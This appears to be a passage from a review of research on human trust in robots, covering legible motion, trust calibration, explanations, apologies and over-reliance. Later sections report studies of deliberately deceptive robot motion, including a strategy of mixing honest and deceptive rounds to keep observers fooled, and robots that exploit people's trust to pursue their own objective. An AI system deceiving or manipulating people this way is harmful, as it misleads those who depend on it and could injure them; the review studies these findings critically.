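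In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper combined the results of five studies in a large working warehouse where people share the floor with mobile robots. The workers were most concerned with how the robots moved, including whether they moved consistently. Legible motion can be inconsistent, because the path that most clearly shows what a robot is reaching for depends on what else is nearby. The robot may therefore reach for the same shelf differently from one day to the next. Someone who works beside it for months may prefer a path that is slightly less clear but never changes.

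## Measured effects on trust

Someone who works beside a robot for months also has to decide how far to trust it. They have to judge whether to hand it a fragile load, turn their back on it, or take over before it makes a mistake. Understandable motion and explanations could help with these decisions, but they could also just improve people's opinion of the robot without helping them predict when it will fail.

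### Three things called trust

Researchers most often measure trust by asking people to rate how reliable or trustworthy they found the robot. They can also measure whether people rely on the robot, for example by letting it carry on or following its lead. Neither measure shows whether the robot deserves that trust, so to find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to compare it with how well the robot performs.

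Suppose a robot arm carries 90 per cent of cups safely but only 30 per cent of glasses. One person estimates a 60 per cent chance of success with either, while another estimates 85 per cent with cups and 35 per cent with glasses. Their average trust is the same, but the first person's estimates are off by 30 points and the second's by only 5, so the second person can tell that it is better to carry the glasses by hand.

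A single trust rating can also mix different judgements. *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019) describes an experiment in which 798 people judged whether robots were reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. Their answers fitted two kinds of trust better than four. One kind covered reliability and capability, and the other covered ethics. A robot might therefore lose one kind of trust and keep the other.

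### Gaining trust or only keeping it

The tea-order study measured trust by asking people how much they agreed with three statements, such as "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time." As with the study's other ratings, only functional motion scored reliably lower than the other types of motion. Dragan says in her thesis that users trust a legible robot more, but the study supports this only when legible motion is compared with functional motion.

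These results suggest that confusing motion reduces trust in a robot, and that making already sensible motion clearer increases it little. One woman told Dragan and colleagues that functional motion made her less confident even when she knew which cup the robot would take. However, participants filled in the questionnaire after working with all three kinds of motion, so they may have rated functional motion lower by comparison. With only 18 participants, the study could also have missed a modest gain in trust from legible motion.

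Most people rated the erratic arm as less trustworthy but continued to rely on it not to hit them. Some leaned away from it.

### Watching a robot open medicine bottles

Explanations can raise ratings even when everyone sees the robot do the same thing. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, showed 150 people two videos of a robot trying to open a medicine bottle, one successful and one not. They divided the participants into five groups of 30:

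- One group saw only the videos.
- One also saw the robot's plan unfold, action by action, as it worked.
- One saw a display of the forces on its gripper.
- One saw both the plan and the forces.
- One read a short text after each video about why the robot had succeeded or failed.

Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without any explanation and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options.

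| Explanation | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Plan | 81.9 | 64% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54% |
| Plan and forces | 82.6 | 64% |
| Text afterwards | 70.1 | 59% |

Seeing the plan, with or without the forces, raised both trust and accuracy compared with no explanation. The evidence for the accuracy gains is stronger. Edmonds and colleagues compared many pairs of groups, and the accuracy gains (p = 0.004 and 0.002) would still be significant after a strict correction for all ten possible pairs, while the trust gains (p = 0.027 and 0.019) would not.

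The text raised accuracy (p = 0.036, again without a correction) but did not change trust. People can evidently learn to predict what a robot will do without trusting it more. Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust because they hold that people trust a machine more when they can predict it. But some lids turn only if the robot pushes them down first, so a person who correctly predicts that the robot will twist the lid without pushing has good reason to expect it to fail.

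The higher ratings also don't show that trust was better calibrated. Every group saw the robot succeed once and fail once, so its performance gave them all the same evidence of its ability. Seeing the plan might have helped people judge how often the robot would succeed, or it might have made the robot look more competent than it was.

### Showing the situations that matter most

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tried to improve calibration directly. They worked with robots that had learned a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Nobody can check a policy in every state, but in most states the choice hardly matters. They therefore show people only the *critical states*, in which a random action would turn out much worse than the best one:

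best Q − average Q > t

Here Q is the value of an action, as in the maze model, and t is a threshold. Suppose a car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. On an empty road the values might be 9, 10 and 10, so the best is 0.3 above the average. If the car in front brakes hard, they might be 8, −40 and −70, so the best is 42 above the average. If t is 10, only the second state is critical.

The values come from the policy's own training, so the list shows what the car has learned to treat as important. If the list includes stopping for people on a crossing but not for people elsewhere in the road, a passenger knows when to be ready to take over. A passenger who sees that it includes stopping at an empty crossing may decide not to ride in the car.

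In the first study, 72 people judged a policy for the video game Pong. Some heard only that it won 95 per cent of its games, and others saw a set of critical states that the researchers had put together. When the set showed the policy making a wrong move, people trusted it much less than when every move was right (p < 0.0001). Their ratings barely changed when the set left out an important state or included an unimportant one. Almost half of those who saw a faultless set still said they would take control in a critical state that the policy could handle.

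The main study compared two policies for steering a simulated car on a motorway. Their overall crash rates were similar, at one crash in 700 time steps for the better policy and one in 640 for the worse, but the worse policy failed in a few simple situations that the better one could manage. Sixty people saw either ten critical states for each policy, ten random states or a one-minute drive. They then rated both policies and said how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

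People who had seen the critical states were more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not reliably distinguish between the two. The trust ratings showed the same pattern, but too weakly to be significant, so a study that used only a trust questionnaire would have missed the main effect.

This is the best evidence here that showing people how a robot behaves can improve calibration, but it has two weaknesses. Participants said what they would do in pictured situations, and nobody's safety depended on their answers. Those who saw critical states were also less inclined to take control from *either* policy, and some of that extra reliance was probably misplaced, since the worse policy failed in at least two of the seven critical situations.

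### Better understanding without higher trust

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tests robots that explain themselves to a person while inferring what that person values. In its game, a person commands three robot scouts that look for a safe path across a map. The person knows how much each of four goals matters, such as saving time and collecting resources. The scouts have to work this out by proposing moves, which the person accepts or rejects.

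The scouts assume that people tend to accept proposals that suit their priorities. They also assume that people choose their answers to teach the scouts those priorities, so the scouts treat an answer as more likely if it would bring their estimate closer to the truth.

The researchers assigned 45 people to each of three groups. The scouts gave the first group no reasons, the second a brief reason for each proposal, and the third a brief reason plus the proposal's drawbacks and the scouts' current estimate of the person's priorities. The researchers then compared the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true ranking. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the scouts scored about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. The scouts used the same software in every group, so the explanations must have improved people's answers.

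Explanations also helped people work out what the scouts thought the priorities were. People who got no explanations were no better at this at the end of the game than at the start. Those who got full explanations did better than either of the other groups in the second half.

Yet trust did not differ significantly between the three groups. Yuan and colleagues measured it by asking people how confident they were in the scouts and whether the scouts' actions might do harm. They point out that the scouts always reached the destination, so people had little reason to distrust them. This fits the tea-order result, in which a robot that was already doing well gained little trust from being clearer.

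Being told that a robot understands people doesn't seem to raise trust in it. In *The robotic mentalist* (Finkel and Krämer, 2022), 200 people asked the robot Pepper to recommend a gift. Beforehand, texts and picture stories presented Pepper as a simple machine, as a robot with beliefs of its own, or as one that also understood other people's beliefs. All three groups gave it similar ratings for competence, trustworthiness and good intentions.

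Finkel and Krämer also measured reliance by offering people Pepper's help in a quiz. Of about 67 people per group, 36 accepted help from the simple machine, 50 from the robot with its own beliefs and 45 from the robot with full theory of mind, which understood others. They report no significant difference (p = 0.448), but their test appears to leave out everyone who refused. With the refusals included, differences this large would arise by chance only about one time in thirty. Even so, people did not accept help most often from the robot with full theory of mind.

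The experiment shows little about robots that actually infer what people think. An operator in the next room controlled Pepper, which asked everyone the same questions and recommended the same three gifts, so its supposed understanding never improved its advice.

### Success, failure and a friendly manner

Whether a robot does its job seems to affect trust more than how it behaves afterwards. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks from a building site. The robot delivered foam bricks in one task and reported how many were left in the other, succeeding once and failing once in each. After a success it showed a glad face. After a failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People rated their trust before starting, at an average of 65.3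 out of 100, and again after each success or failure.

| Moment | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success and a glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Trust ratings fell by about 20 points after each failure and recovered by about 8 after the apology. Naderi and colleagues credit the apology with this recovery, but no group saw the robot fail without apologising, so some of the trust might have come back anyway. Ratings also rose after a success, but the robot always showed a glad face when it succeeded, so it is unclear how much the face contributed.

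An apology also gives people no information about whether the robot will succeed next time, so any trust it restores may be undeserved. The separate questionnaire items are reassuring because, after the apology in the delivery task, ratings of the robot's warmth returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence and consistency reached only the low 60s. People seem to have accepted the apology but still taken the failure into account.

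A pilot study suggests that a robot's manner can affect how much people trust it. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people solve two puzzles with a small talking robot that ran without a hidden operator. A *responsive* version encouraged people and offered help when they seemed stuck or frustrated. A *neutral* version mostly answered questions. Among the 24 people in the main analysis, average trust on one questionnaire was 67 out of 100 with the responsive robot and 39 with the neutral one. On another questionnaire, the averages were 77 and 59. Puzzle accuracy was 66 per cent with the responsive robot and 60 per cent with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

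The responsive robot used kinder words, but it also gave helpful guidance in 84 per cent of exchanges, compared with 68 per cent for the neutral one, so people may have trusted it more because it was more useful. The main analysis left out five people whose speech the robot mostly failed to recognise. Including them reduced the estimated effect on trust from about 15 points to 7 on the first questionnaire and from 13 to 7 on the second, and neither of these smaller effects was clearly different from zero. Friendly behaviour seems to raise trust less when the robot can't understand what people say.

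### Following a robot that is wrong

Trust can also be too high. In a 2016 study by Robinette and colleagues, people followed a faulty robot in a simulated emergency evacuation. Following the robot is a measure of reliance, and a mistake in a real fire would be far more serious than one in the tea-order study. Naderi and colleagues report that the study had 26 participants, and contrast its result with findings that faulty navigation makes people less willing to follow a robot's guidance.

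Inverse planning suggests one reason people might follow a robot. Suppose an exit sign points left, but the robot leads people to the right. A working robot would do this only if the left exit were blocked, while a faulty one picks a direction at random. Before the robot moves, people think there is a 20 per cent chance that the left exit is blocked. The table shows what they should think afterwards.

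| Chance that the robot works, before it moves | Chance that the left exit is blocked, after it goes right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 0% | 20% |

To someone who assumes that the robot is rational and well informed, a mistake looks like inside knowledge. Even a person who has seen the robot get lost and now gives it a 50 per cent chance of working should take the detour seriously. If running into a blocked exit would be much worse than taking a longer route, following the robot may be a sensible gamble. It is therefore hard to tell from reliance alone how much people trust a robot, without also knowing what they think is at stake. (These numbers are illustrative, and the evacuation study may have had other causes, such as people's trust in the experimenters.)

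A robot could also deliberately use people's assumption that it acts rationally. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* models the interaction as a game in which the person doesn't know the robot's objective and learns about it by trusting that the robot's actions are rational. A robot that accounts for this trust can do better at its own objective by acting differently from what the person expects. In a user study, robots that planned for trusting people behaved more communicatively and got people more involved, so the result need not be harmful.

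### Motion that suggests the wrong goal

Deceptive motion uses the same mathematics as legible motion, with the aim reversed. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, had the robot make the observer's probability for the true goal as low as possible along the path:

minimise ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) dt

In the two-cup example, a sideways move to (1, 0) made the observer 77 per cent sure that the robot wanted the right-hand cup. But a robot that wants the left-hand cup can make the same move and then turn back.

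The longer version, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), reports seven studies. When six people designed deceptive paths for a dot on a screen, they exaggerated towards the wrong goal in 67 per cent of cases. The formula produces the same strategy. Other versions use ambiguity, keeping both goals equally likely for as long as possible, or switch between suggesting one goal and the other. In a test with 313 people, exaggeration fooled them most, followed by ambiguity.

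Twelve people then played a game against a real robot arm, trying to guess which of two bottles it would take and grab that bottle first. The arm moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Ratings of its trustworthiness fell after the deception (p < 0.01), while ratings of its skill as an opponent rose. One player's trust did not fall, because the robot had broken no rules. Seven of the 12 thought the robot had misled them on purpose. Three others thought it had to move that way, for instance to stretch out its arm. People who explain away a misleading movement have less reason to be wary next time.

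In the last study, 51 people watched a dot approach one of two goals in six rounds and guessed halfway through each round where it was going. For one group, the dot exaggerated its movement towards the wrong goal every time. This fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer people by the sixth, since they could learn to pick the opposite goal. For another group, the dot was deceptive in the first round and then honest or deceptive with equal probability. This mixture fooled people more often over the six rounds than constant exaggeration or constant ambiguity. Dragan and colleagues suggest that the honest rounds kept people believing what the movement seemed to show.

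Whether such deception is wrong may depend on what it conceals. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* distinguishes deception about the outside world, about a robot's superficial states, and about its hidden states. A robot that looks sad about dropping a brick seems to belong in the second group, and an arm that disguises its target in the third. Both may be harmless in a game, but an arm that disguises its target could injure someone in a workshop.

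### Persuading and informing

Critics can argue that legibility is a technique of persuasion, because the same calculation can produce both honest and deceptive motion. The program searches for motion that will change what the observer believes, and the observer can't tell whether the goal it conveys is the robot's real one. Even honest motion may lead people to believe more than it shows. A robot arm whose camera misses clear glass could make it obvious that it is reaching for the red cup and still knock over a glass in front of it. If people trust the arm more because they understood where it was going, they have treated a clear intention as evidence of ability.

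Arguably, researchers should judge legibility by whether people predict the robot correctly, not by trust ratings. By this standard, deceptive motion fails because people name the wrong goal. The written explanations of the bottle-opening robot did some good even though they didn't raise anyone's trust, and so did the scouts' explanations of their priorities. An apology would be useful only if it helped people predict whether the robot would fail again.

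A test of trust has to cover whether people can predict the robot's success as well as its goal. In most studies of legible motion, people predict only which object the robot will take, and they can be right about that but wrong about whether it will manage to pick the object up. The test also has to cover enough occasions, since a robot that misleads people half the time can look trustworthy in a short test. For an arm that handles cups well and glasses badly, researchers could ask people before each reach what it will take and how likely it is to succeed, then compare their answers with what happens. If clearer motion made the first answer more accurate but the second less accurate, the robot would be easier to work with and more dangerous to rely on.
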